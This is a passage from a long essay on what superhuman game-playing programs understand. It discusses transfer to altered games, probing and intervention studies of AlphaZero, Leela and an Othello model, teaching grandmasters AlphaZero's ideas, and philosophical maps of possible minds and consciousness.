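Their notes were often sensible. One agent had written that it should seal gaps shared by several escape routes. In its fiftieth game of CircleCat, it noticed that the cat was two rows from the edge but did not start blocking the exits until the cat was one row away, and the cat got out. The agent then lengthened its notes by about a tenth. In the next game, it again let the cat come within one row of the edge with two exits open. It blocked one, and the cat escaped through the other, the same cell as before.

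An Othello agent knew that it needed to keep moves available, but it ran out in two games in a row, losing 12–24 and 11–25. Another agent wrongly announced a winning move in Connect Four, apparently because it had misjudged where the disc would land or whether it completed a line.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the agents pick up the vocabulary of strategy more easily than the ability to use it. By Ryle's standard, the agents don't know how to play. Thompson's table, by contrast, played perfectly but couldn't explain its moves.

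The results don't show that language models in general have this problem. The study compared four ways of storing lessons, and a stronger model might make better use of the same notes. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games and acted on them. The human sample was also small, with nine to 12 players per game after the researchers removed incomplete sessions.

Win rates alone would not have shown most of what the students learned. Their median win rate rose from 0 to 10 per cent in Connect Four and did not change in the other two games. Their moves had improved, but not yet enough to beat these opponents.

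### When does a failure count against the original skill?

A chess grandmaster who tries shogi for the first time will lose to ordinary club players, but nobody would conclude that the grandmaster had never learned chess. Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so an exchange that would win a chess game may be a blunder in shogi. Failure after a change like this shows only that the skill doesn't extend to the new game.

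Practice can show whether anything carried over. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his memory by how much faster he relearned lists of syllables than he had learned them the first time. The same method works for games:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{practice an experienced player needs}}{\text{practice a beginner needs}}$$

If a trained program needs 2 million games to master a variation that takes an untrained copy 10 million, its earlier training has cut the practice needed by 80 per cent. Earlier training can help this much even if the program loses every game on the first day. If the trained program needs as many games as the untrained copy, either the two games have little in common or the program learned the first one in a form it can't reuse.

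The change to Pong is different because the player still has to meet the ball with the paddle, so failure in the altered game can show something about what the program learned from the original. A program that fails when the opponent stands still must have been relying on the opponent's position all along, even though its scores looked like those of a program that tracked the ball.

This doesn't show that the program couldn't play the original. Ordinary one-player Pong has only one opponent, which always follows the ball, so the shortcut works in every game, much as always taking the whole heap of 2 wins every game from Zhou and Riis's full board. The program knows how to beat that opponent, but if knowing how to play Pong includes returning the ball to any opponent, it doesn't know how to play.

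KataGo's failure is harder to excuse, because the rules of Go already allow rings of stones. The researchers who beat it didn't have to change the game.

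## Do self-taught programs form concepts that people can recognise and learn?

However we vary the games, we can only guess from a player's moves how the player chose them. Researchers can record every number a neural network computes as it processes a position, but they can't make an equivalent record of a grandmaster's thinking. The network's numbers are hard to interpret because there are a great many of them and none has a label.

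### Reading a concept out of a network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They mainly used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to test whether a given concept can be read from it.

Suppose the concept is that the player to move can capture the enemy queen. A short program can check this for any position, so the researchers can collect tens of thousands of positions from human games, half with such a capture and half without. They run each one through AlphaZero's network and record the activity at a single layer, which consists of 16,384 numbers (256 for each square). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

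$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{z} + b)}}$$

where **z** is the activity, **w** the weights and b a constant. Training adjusts the weights so that the probabilities match the right answers as closely as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Imagine a layer with only three numbers, for which training has produced the weights 2, 0 and 1 and a b of −1.5. A position with activity 1, 3 and 0.5 gets a total of 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1, or a probability of 73 per cent, so the probe answers yes.

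The researchers then test the probe on new positions and score it by how much better it does than guessing.

A high probe score can mislead because the board itself already determines whether the queen can be captured, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from any layer, even in an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues therefore kept their probes simple and compared them with probes trained on the raw board. The main weakness, which is harder to fix, is that information a probe can read out may play no part in choosing the move. A doctor might be able to tell from a chess player's pulse that the player is losing, even though the pulse doesn't choose the moves. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's activity and see whether its moves change too. McGrath and colleagues did not do this, and they say that their probes show only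 a correlation.

### What AlphaZero picked up, and when

They probed each of the network's 20 main layers at many points during a million-step training run. They took some of their concepts from the part of Stockfish 8 that scores positions and wrote 116 more themselves.

The researchers found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. Before training step 16,000, the probes accounted for very little of the variation in Stockfish's overall score between positions. By step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than 75 per cent of it. Many other concepts began to appear around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run from scratch gave much the same results.

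The researchers also tried to predict the value network's output from these concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners also tend to learn what the pieces are worth before they learn to worry about the king. However, AlphaZero's openings did not develop in the same order as human openings have over the centuries.

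In the trained network, a probe for whether a queen can be captured becomes more accurate over the first few layers, while a probe for whether the opponent threatens mate in one move keeps improving throughout the network. The network therefore seems to compute some of the opponent's possible moves before any tree search.

The researchers also found a pattern in the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because its search plays out exchanges before it scores a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the possible capture. AlphaZero's evaluation of positions resembles Stockfish's, but differs where the two programs require different information.

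Other concepts barely showed up, and many of these involved pawns. The researchers think their penalty on weights may be part of the reason, since the board has more pawns than any other kind of piece.

AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have learned these concepts by imitation. The most likely explanation is that they are useful to anyone who plays chess well. But a probe can find only the concepts that someone has thought to look for. The results show that AlphaZero formed some concepts that people recognise, but not how much of its play depends on others that nobody has named.

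### Do human concepts fade in the deeper layers?

Some concepts, including threats and the difference in material, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from a similar drop. They probed the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues built to play without search, which isn't self-taught because it learned from Stockfish's ratings. They tested for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares from which a knight is hard to drive away). Their probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but typically between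 50 and 65 per cent accurate by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that as the network gets closer to choosing a move, its representation of the game becomes alien to people.

They also used positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order. These are the average accuracies over the six concepts:

| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
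|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with few non-zero weights | 82% | 74% | 72% |
| Ordinary linear (logistic regression) | 77% | 69% | 65% |
| Small neural network | 62% | 55% | 60% |

The last row suggests that the low scores are partly due to the probes. The small neural network did worst on every concept, probably because it had too few examples. It reads all the activity in a layer and can pick up more complicated patterns than the other two probes, so with enough examples it should do at least as well. The standard positions came from a collection of only 1,500, while McGrath and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 100,000. With so few examples, a low score in a deep layer may mean only that the concept has become harder to extract.

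Weak probes can't fully explain the poor results on the later layers, because the same probes did much better on the early ones. The network's representations do change between the early and late layers, but they aren't necessarily becoming alien to human thinking. The network rates one candidate move at a time, so its last layers have to produce a rating and no longer need to describe the position. Similarly, a grandmaster who has finished weighing up a move doesn't need to keep thinking about outposts.

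The drop on Chess960 is also smaller than Lomasov and colleagues say. Their abstract gives it as 10 to 20 per cent, but their results show falls of between 1.5 and 12 percentage points, averaging about 7.6. They take the drop as a sign that the network had memorised patterns. But the probes may have memorised patterns instead, for example by associating an outpost with the pawn formations that usually surround one in standard chess. Training the linear probes on Chess960 positions didn't help, but there were only 240 of them. The network plays Chess960 at closer to an amateur's level, which is better evidence that it depends on familiar positions.

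### Looking ahead without searching

Unlike McGrath and colleagues, other researchers have changed the activity inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network with the search switched off. This transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could change what it had computed about one square without changing the rest.

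In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should already be computing something important about h4, although no piece will land there until the third half-move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of the board with one small change that ruined the combination. They ran the network on the original board, but at one layer they replaced its numbers for a single square with those from the altered board. In the early layers, only the altered square mattered. In the middle layers it was h4, and in the last layers it was g6, where the knight was about to go.

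The same thing happened across about 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third half-move's square was on average enough to cut the probability of the right move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from that square, the altered square and the first move's square, 61 squares remain, and replacing the numbers for the most important of them would have cut the probability only to about 37 per cent.

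The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe correctly identified the square of the third half-move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy.

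Leela's network solved these puzzles and a weaker one didn't, so look-ahead was most likely to show up there. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect as far as the fifth half-move and, weakly, to the seventh. Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one line, the network often chose the other.

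Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the activity of a newer Leela network into thousands of separate features, many of which have a plain meaning in chess. One, for example, marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Their main example is a position in which White can give mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and slightly preferred a pawn capture. The researchers then altered particular features:

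| Change inside the network | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Subtracting, at double strength, three features that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 0.7% |
| Copying the "enemy rook defends this square" feature to h7 | 9.3% |
| Removing the feature that marks White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The first two changes have the effects a chess player would predict, because the capture isn't mate if the bishop doesn't protect the queen or if a rook defends the pawn. The third is stranger, because the pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate. But removing the pawn from the actual board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the network gave too much weight to defence. This is a detailed study of one position, so it shows what such a network can contain, but not how often its mistakes have this cause.

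*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found something similar in thousands of positions by working out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network ranked the right move first at some middle layer but ended up choosing a different one. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. In 97 per cent of them, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

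A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a program lacks the relevant concept, since the program may have computed the right answer and then played something else. This probably doesn't explain KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. Its estimate of its chance of winning was as wrong as its moves, so nothing suggests that it had detected the danger and then discarded that result.

### A board that the network never saw

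AlphaZero and Leela receive the position as their input. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network given only lists of moves would work out the position. They used Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs and turn them over. One move can change the colour of many discs, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some work.

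The researchers trained a small language model to continue lists of moves, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. The first version wasn't simply repeating games from memory, because its error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent when the researchers left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves.

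Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of the squares, little better than on an untrained network, while a slightly more flexible probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. A year later, Neel Nanda and two colleagues showed why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The original probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network represented which discs belonged to the player whose turn it was. Once the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", linear probes could read the board. Lomasov and colleagues may have had the same problem in the deeper layers of their chess network.

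Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal board by changing the network's activity until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. They then looked at which moves the network predicted. It made an average of 0.12 errors about which moves were legal on the edited board, compared with the 2.68 it would have made if it had ignored the edit. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, so the network was using its internal board to choose moves.

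*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as strong evidence that a language model can track a changing situation. It compares the discovery to hearing someone outside call out legal moves in your game and then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave the same two networks a harder test. Two different openings can lead to the same position, and from then on the same moves are legal. A network with a coherent picture of the board should therefore accept the same continuations after either opening. The network trained on random games did so for 98 per cent of positions, while the one trained on championship games almost never did.

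Vafa and colleagues then let each network play out whole games, sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one:

| Share of moves replaced | Championship network: games with no illegal move | Random-game network: games with no illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |

The championship network never broke the rules when left alone, because its own moves kept it in familiar positions. Its ability to play legally, which is the only skill at issue here, was reliable from the starting position but not from unfamiliar ones.

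Li and colleagues' probes are consistent with this result. For the network trained on championship games, their best probe was wrong about 9.4 per cent of the squares. That is about six wrong squares out of 64, a larger error than the percentage may suggest. For the network trained on random games, it was wrong about roughly one square.

The test with different openings was somewhat unfair to the championship network. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted only if the network gave each of its moves a probability above 1 per cent, and a network trained to imitate good players may give a legal but terrible move less than that. The test with replaced moves is fairer, because an illegal move is a mistake by any standard. But the network trained on random games also had nearly 180 times as many games as the championship network, so we can't tell whether the random games helped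 because they were more varied or because there were more of them.

### Can grandmasters learn AlphaZero's ideas?

Most of this research looks for human concepts in the program. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead searched AlphaZero for concepts that people don't have.

The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activity that goes with a particular plan, and looked for such directions using both AlphaZero's network and its search. They kept only concepts that were new and could be taught. To check that a concept was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with human games and looked for something the human games lacked. To check that it could be taught, they tried teaching it to another program that didn't have it and tested whether this helped that program choose moves.

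For each remaining concept, the researchers chose positions that illustrated it well. In one of these, most chess players would continue an attack on one side of the board by taking on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1, preparing to move its pieces to the other side. The researchers say this is the only way to keep an advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then tried again. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second attempt. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

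This evidence is encouraging but limited. The study compared only four players with their own earlier results. It had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. An answer counted as right if it agreed with AlphaZero's, so the players might partly have learned to guess what AlphaZero would do. If the puzzles always have surprising answers, for example, players can score better by distrusting the obvious move. To rule this out, the researchers could have mixed in positions where the obvious move was best.

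The players learned the concepts from examples, as people often learn chess, without any description in words. This worked because they already knew so much, which is why Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters. A club player shown the queen's retreat to c1 might see only a backward move. So the concepts may be learnable only by people who already play at the top level.

### What people have learned from programs' moves

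Go players have been trying to learn from programs on a much larger scale since AlphaGo appeared in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a superhuman program would have chosen. The professionals made clearly better decisions after AlphaGo. They also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be better than new moves had been before.

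It is hard to say how much of this is understanding. A professional who memorises a program's opening will get better marks for those moves even without knowing why they work. Because a program gave the marks, players might also improve their marks just by choosing the kinds of moves that programs rate highly. But programs like this beat every professional, so those moves are mostly worth playing. The new moves are more interesting, because a player who makes a good move that nobody has played before isn't copying an earlier human game, though the move could still have come from practice with a program at home.

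An earlier attempt to learn from a computer was less successful. For more than a century, most chess books said that a lone knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain position. In the 1980s Ken Thompson's table for this ending showed that the bishops win anyway, although it can take them 66 moves. John Roycroft, an authority on chess endings, studied the ending at length with the table to consult, but did not fully master it. He described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). Peter Leko learned the ending of queen against rook in only one night, but that win is shorter and simpler.

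Roycroft's difficulty may mean that this ending lies outside the human window, or only that a table is a poor way to learn it. A student can learn from a table that a move is wrong, but not what it has in common with their last ten mistakes. Schut and colleagues tried to supply this missing information by grouping positions that call for the same idea.

### Can a machine explain the moves?

A good teacher would also say what the idea is. McGrath and colleagues mention DecodeChess, a program that explains positions in words. It counts a concept as relevant only if a large search shows that the concept affects the course of the game. Language models comment more fluently, but they can describe threats that aren't on the board.

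Researchers have therefore paired language models with chess programs. Jaechang Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used probes like McGrath's to find which concepts mattered most in a position, then had a language model write comments about them. Human judges found the comments accurate and informative. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one that can also consult Stockfish is likely to make fewer mistakes.

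We can check some of what such a commentator writes. If it claims that a move wins a knight, we can play out the line. A claim that a move "improves the coordination of the pieces" is harder to check. It could be the main point of the move or just something that sounds right after any good move. One test would be to give a student the explanation and see whether it helps in new positions more than seeing the move alone.

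An explanation can also be accurate about the position but wrong about why the program preferred a move. A commentator could correctly say that the queen capture on h7 is mate because the bishop protects the queen. But the true explanation of why Leela's network preferred the pawn capture would involve a pawn on g2 that no human teacher would think of mentioning. To give that explanation, a language model would have to interpret the network's features. Lin and colleagues report that language models still can't do this reliably, even when given the board and the squares where each feature is active.

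This may not matter much to someone who wants to get better at chess, because a student needs to know why the move is good, not how the program came to choose it. But it matters if we want to use the explanation as evidence that the program understands its own move. If a language model writes the explanation after Stockfish has chosen the move, the explanation shows that the language model can make sense of the move. The same language model could also explain a move from Thompson's table.

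## What does superhuman play tell us about the range of possible minds?

Researchers who looked inside Leela's network found some things a chess player would recognise, such as a bishop's protection of the queen, and others that would seem odd, such as the influence of an irrelevant pawn. It's hard to say whether such a program thinks as people do, because it resembles them only in some ways. The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued in 1984 that we should expect cases like this. He wanted researchers to stop dividing the world into things with and without minds, and to describe in detail how systems differ.

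### Many differences and no single boundary

Adults differ from infants, chimpanzees differ from mice, and machines differ from all of these and from one another, since identical computers can run different programs. Sloman called this range the space of possible minds. He proposed to classify what each kind of system can do, including things it does internally, such as recognising a face, and then to explain what makes each ability possible. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's paper at length in *The Book of Minds*.

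He expected to find many extremes and many discontinuities rather than a single scale from mindless to clever. Adding a fifth piece to Thompson's endgame table just produces a much larger table, but letting the program search from positions the table doesn't cover is a different kind of change. A chess program can go through several changes of this second kind without any one of them being the point where it acquires a mind.

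On Sloman's view, we should ask which abilities AlphaZero has instead of whether it is a mind. It learned from experience to judge positions and compare lines of play, but the finished program can't learn from its defeats or talk about them.

In the 1990s Sloman added a second space, made up of the sets of requirements that a system might have to meet. He called each set a niche. Several designs can suit the same niche, each with its own drawbacks, as the four programs for queen against rook do. So we can't tell which design a system has just by seeing that it meets the requirements.

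Ball has since argued for mapping minds without treating the human mind as the standard. According to a synopsis of his talk from AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, using that standard can lead us to see AI as more human than it is and to think of human thought as merely mechanical.

### A small dot on a large map

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, draws a map of possible minds on which all human minds fit into a tiny dot. People share one brain architecture because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ too much. AI programs have no such shared design, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least use the same enzyme to make the molecule that powers their cells.

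He also offers an argument from numbers. Consider only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim that all minds do something therefore has an enormous number of chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

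Counting programs exaggerates the variety of possible minds, because adding an instruction that does nothing produces a new program but not a new kind of mind. A general claim can still hold across a large number of designs. Infinitely many programs win at Nim whenever a win is possible, and they all do so by leaving a nim-sum of zero, because the rules allow no other way.

Possible designs may also be far more varied than the ones we will encounter. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's argument for discussion, a reader asked about the AI systems that people could invent in the near future. Programmers mostly reuse methods that have worked before. The strongest chess programs combine search with a neural network, and many also use endgame tables.

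Yudkowsky gives no test for whether a chess program counts as a mind. But he doesn't count natural selection as one, although it produces very effective designs, so on his view being good at reaching some result can't be enough to make something a mind. Yampolskiy's assumption that all minds are software doesn't tell us whether a chess program is a mind either, since some software might not be.

### Where would a chess program go?

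Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, uses a simpler map in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). It plots how human-like something is against its capacity for consciousness. A brick scores zero on both, and bees, octopuses and cats fall somewhere between bricks and people. Shanahan argues that the region for things both utterly unlike us and highly conscious is empty, because we would have no use for the word "conscious" in describing behaviour we found completely unintelligible. He calls this region the void of inscrutability. He also grants that the diagram is philosophically problematic and says its purpose is rhetorical.

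Shanahan doesn't say where game-playing programs belong among possible minds, but his earlier work suggests an answer. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he argues that we can't sensibly debate whether something is conscious unless we could, in principle, meet it in a shared world and see purpose in what it does there. We can meet an octopus by putting on diving gear. His harder case is a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. Suppose scientists discover that the cube is running a simulated world with a creature in it, and engineers find a way to put an object into that world. People could then interact with the creature, and the debate about its consciousness could begin.

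AlphaZero doesn't qualify, because it has no body, real or simulated, and moves among no objects. It would therefore go near the brick. Its complexity makes no difference, since Shanahan treats complexity as separate from consciousness. He bases talk of awareness on watching something approach, avoid and handle the things around it. A chess game doesn't show this, though a chess player might object that a game is a meeting, because each side has to respond to what the other is trying to do. By Shanahan's standard, DeepMind's agent for unfamiliar tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world comes closer than AlphaZero, although it is much weaker at chess.

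### Lyre's dimensions

The philosopher Holger Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, chose dimensions that suit AI systems in particular:

- Generalisation is how wide a range of problems the system can handle.
- Grounding is how far the things it processes have meaning for it.
- "Self-x" capacities are things it can do to or for itself, such as learning, repairing itself or explaining its own actions.

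In *The State Space of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Lyre divides these further into ten dimensions, including three for grounding and six for self-x capacities.

Deep Blue is near the zero point, since it played only chess and didn't learn. AlphaGo is much further along the scale for self-learning, and AlphaZero also scores higher for generalisation because it mastered three games. However, that generalisation score applies only to AlphaZero's training method, since each trained copy plays one game, as Deep Blue did. Language models have a better claim to generality. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that current AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

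None of the game programs has much grounding. Lyre's example is DeepMind's Atari player, which learned to dig a tunnel through the bricks in Breakout and send the ball behind the wall, a trick its developers hadn't known. A person sees a ball and a bat, but the program received only pixels and had no experience of real balls. It may still have learned to treat certain groups of pixels as a unit that behaves in a regular way. The ball would then have a meaning within the game, like a knight in chess. Lyre thinks researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether this happened.

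Lyre reaches two answers for Go. The first is that stones don't stand for anything outside the game, so a program that grasps their role in it has all the meaning that play requires. The second draws on Wittgenstein, who held that following a rule depends on a shared practice. Wittgenstein imagined a god creating a copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes, in which someone makes the same marks as a mathematician doing a sum. Lyre takes him to mean that this person isn't calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds the marks. On that view, AlphaGo isn't playing Go. But AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in public under agreed rules, and professionals have copied its moves, so its games have a place in the human practice even if the program is unaware of it.

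Lyre also thinks Block's objection to machines that look up their replies loses force to the extent that a system is self-taught. But how a player acquired its skill doesn't determine how it produces its moves. The table that Zhou and Riis trained on Nim was self-taught, and it still stored each position separately.

### What can we infer from the moves?

A method of play isn't necessarily alien just because nobody has worked it out yet, though people often infer a strange mind from strange play. The British Council's *Artificial intelligence* says we can follow Deep Blue's line of thought, but calls AlphaGo's thinking unknowable and hence "alien and otherworldly". But nobody could follow Deep Blue's whole search, and researchers have since traced part of how networks similar to AlphaGo's choose a move.

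Suppose three players sit behind a screen. One uses Thompson's table, another is a search engine, and the third is a network that taught itself and picks moves without searching. All three win the queen against rook ending as quickly as possible and break ties in the same way, so they play exactly the same moves. We would have to use other observations to tell them apart:

| Observation | Table | Search engine | Network |
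|---|---|---|---|
| Extra thinking time | Makes no difference | Helps when the engine had not finished searching | Makes no difference |
| Errors outside this ending | It has no entry to consult | It misses things just beyond the depth it reaches | It misjudges positions of a kind that were rare in training |
| Games needed to learn | None | None | Very many |
| Altering one stored number | Affects only choices that involve that position | Can affect many positions, for example if the number is the value of a rook | Slightly affects the output for many positions |

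Thinking time separates the search engine from the other two, and altering a stored number separates the table from the network.

The moves fail to separate them for a reason that we can write down. If A and B are two possible designs and E is something we observe, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

After an observation, we multiply the odds of A against B by how much more likely A was than B to produce it. Suppose we think a hidden player is equally likely to be a network or a search engine, and that either would win 99.9 per cent of its games. Each win multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay even however many wins we see. Now suppose we show the player an unusual position that a network would misjudge 60 per cent of the time and a search engine 5 per cent (these two figures are invented). A mistake would make a network 12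 times as likely as a search engine, while a correct answer would make a search engine about 2.4 times as likely as a network (0.95 divided by 0.40).

This method compares only designs that we have already thought of. If the range of possible designs is nearly as wide as Yudkowsky believes, an unfamiliar one might make the same mistake for a different reason. Many programs also combine designs. AlphaZero improves with thinking time because it searches, but it also makes a network's errors. If it consulted endgame tables too, it would behave like all three players within one game.

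The number of games a player needs for training is weaker evidence of how it works than it seems. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes watching the Atari program learn Space Invaders. Its gunship flickered about uselessly for hours before the program became very good. He concluded that it did not understand the game as people do, in terms of objects and simple rules. Lyre also takes the huge number of training games as a sign that the program's design differs from ours. They may both be right about that program, but EfficientZero, also a neural network, needed far less practice. How a player performs in a changed game, such as Pong with a motionless opponent, is better evidence of how it works.

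Playing strength is a poor guide to the range of possible minds. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) discusses AI that goes beyond the human level, but excludes anything we could get just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Similarly, a chess program that loses to masters on a slow computer may beat them on a fast one without any change in its design.

### Do hard problems force similar solutions?

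Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, probably because there are only a few good ways to form an image. If there are also only a few good ways to play Go, a superhuman program might have to work much as a human expert does, however different it was at the start. Some of Sloman's later work supports this possibility. In *Can we design a mind?* (2002), he argues that the space of designs has an intelligible structure, which limited what evolution could produce, and he rejects the idea that evolved minds are random tangles that happen to work.

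Programs that learn by self-play rediscover some human ideas. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings and played it often at some stage of its training. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences in Go. However, it learned only late in its training to deal with ladders, a chasing capture that beginners meet in their first lessons. McGrath and colleagues found that separately trained copies of AlphaZero settled on different replies to the Spanish opening, one of the oldest in chess.

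These openings are evidence that the players converge on the same moves. We would expect this if most other openings are worse, and we learn little from it about how the players found them. The concepts that probes can read from AlphaZero's network are better evidence of how players choose moves, since they concern what happens before the move. But a person and a program could both keep track of king safety and work it out differently.

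Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become larger and more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways. To compare two networks, they used captioned pictures and checked which other items each network represented most similarly to a given item. The score is 1 if a vision network and a language network give the same matches for every item. More capable language models matched vision models better, but the best scores were only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

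Critics point out that some measures of similarity rise simply because the networks are larger. Developers also tend to copy one another's designs and train on similar data, which would make their networks alike even if other good solutions existed. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems built for one narrow task may not converge, and most superhuman game players are such systems.

A hard task can also lead programs with different designs to a similar solution that isn't the human one. KataGo and the vision transformer are designed differently, but both misjudged rings of stones after training by self-play. They seem to have learned a similar way of judging groups, which isn't the one that human novices learn.

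### Is winning evidence of consciousness?

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth distinguishes intelligence, which we measure by what a system does, from consciousness, which depends mostly on what the system is. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he holds, against Shanahan, that there is a fact about whether something is conscious and that social agreement can't decide it. Shanahan thinks that only what we can share and observe counts, namely behaviour and the mechanisms behind it.

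They disagree about what consciousness is, but neither gives us a reason to look for it in game results. A beginner who loses every game to KataGo is conscious, and wouldn't become more conscious by improving, so among humans, consciousness isn't related to strength at games. Octopuses can't play chess, but the UK Parliament recognised them as sentient in 2022. Shanahan recounts that this followed a scientific review, which found with high confidence that they met seven of eight criteria concerning their behaviour and nervous systems.

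Few people have been tempted to see game programs as conscious. *Behaviourism's revenge* observes that Deep Blue succeeded by working unlike a human, using a search that no person could imitate. The temptation is much stronger with more recent systems that talk and form relationships with people.

Moral standing is a further difficulty, because it may depend on whether a system can suffer as well as on whether it is aware of anything. *Wisdom Of The Week* (2016) reproduces part of an essay in which Shanahan argues that human adults have both capacities, but a machine could have one without the other. A human-level AI might be aware of the world and of itself but feel no emotion. Shanahan also imagines two human-level AIs that both behave very strangely. After long acquaintance, we would accept one as a fellow conscious being but could never see the other that way.

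Being trained to win doesn't necessarily make a program mind losing. AlphaZero's value network learns from the gap between its prediction and the result, so a surprising win changes it as much as a surprising loss, and a loss it predicted exactly hardly changes it. In self-play, every decisive game also gives AlphaZero both a win and a loss. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero feels nothing, but the −1 it gets for a loss serves to correct a forecast and isn't by itself a sign of distress.

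The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* that we don't know whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious, and that we will have built thousands or millions of disputed cases before we find out. To reduce that uncertainty, we have to start from some account of what consciousness requires. In global workspace theory, for example, a stimulus becomes conscious when its influence spreads through the whole brain. We could apply the theory to a Go program by examining how information travels inside it, without knowing whether it had ever won a game.
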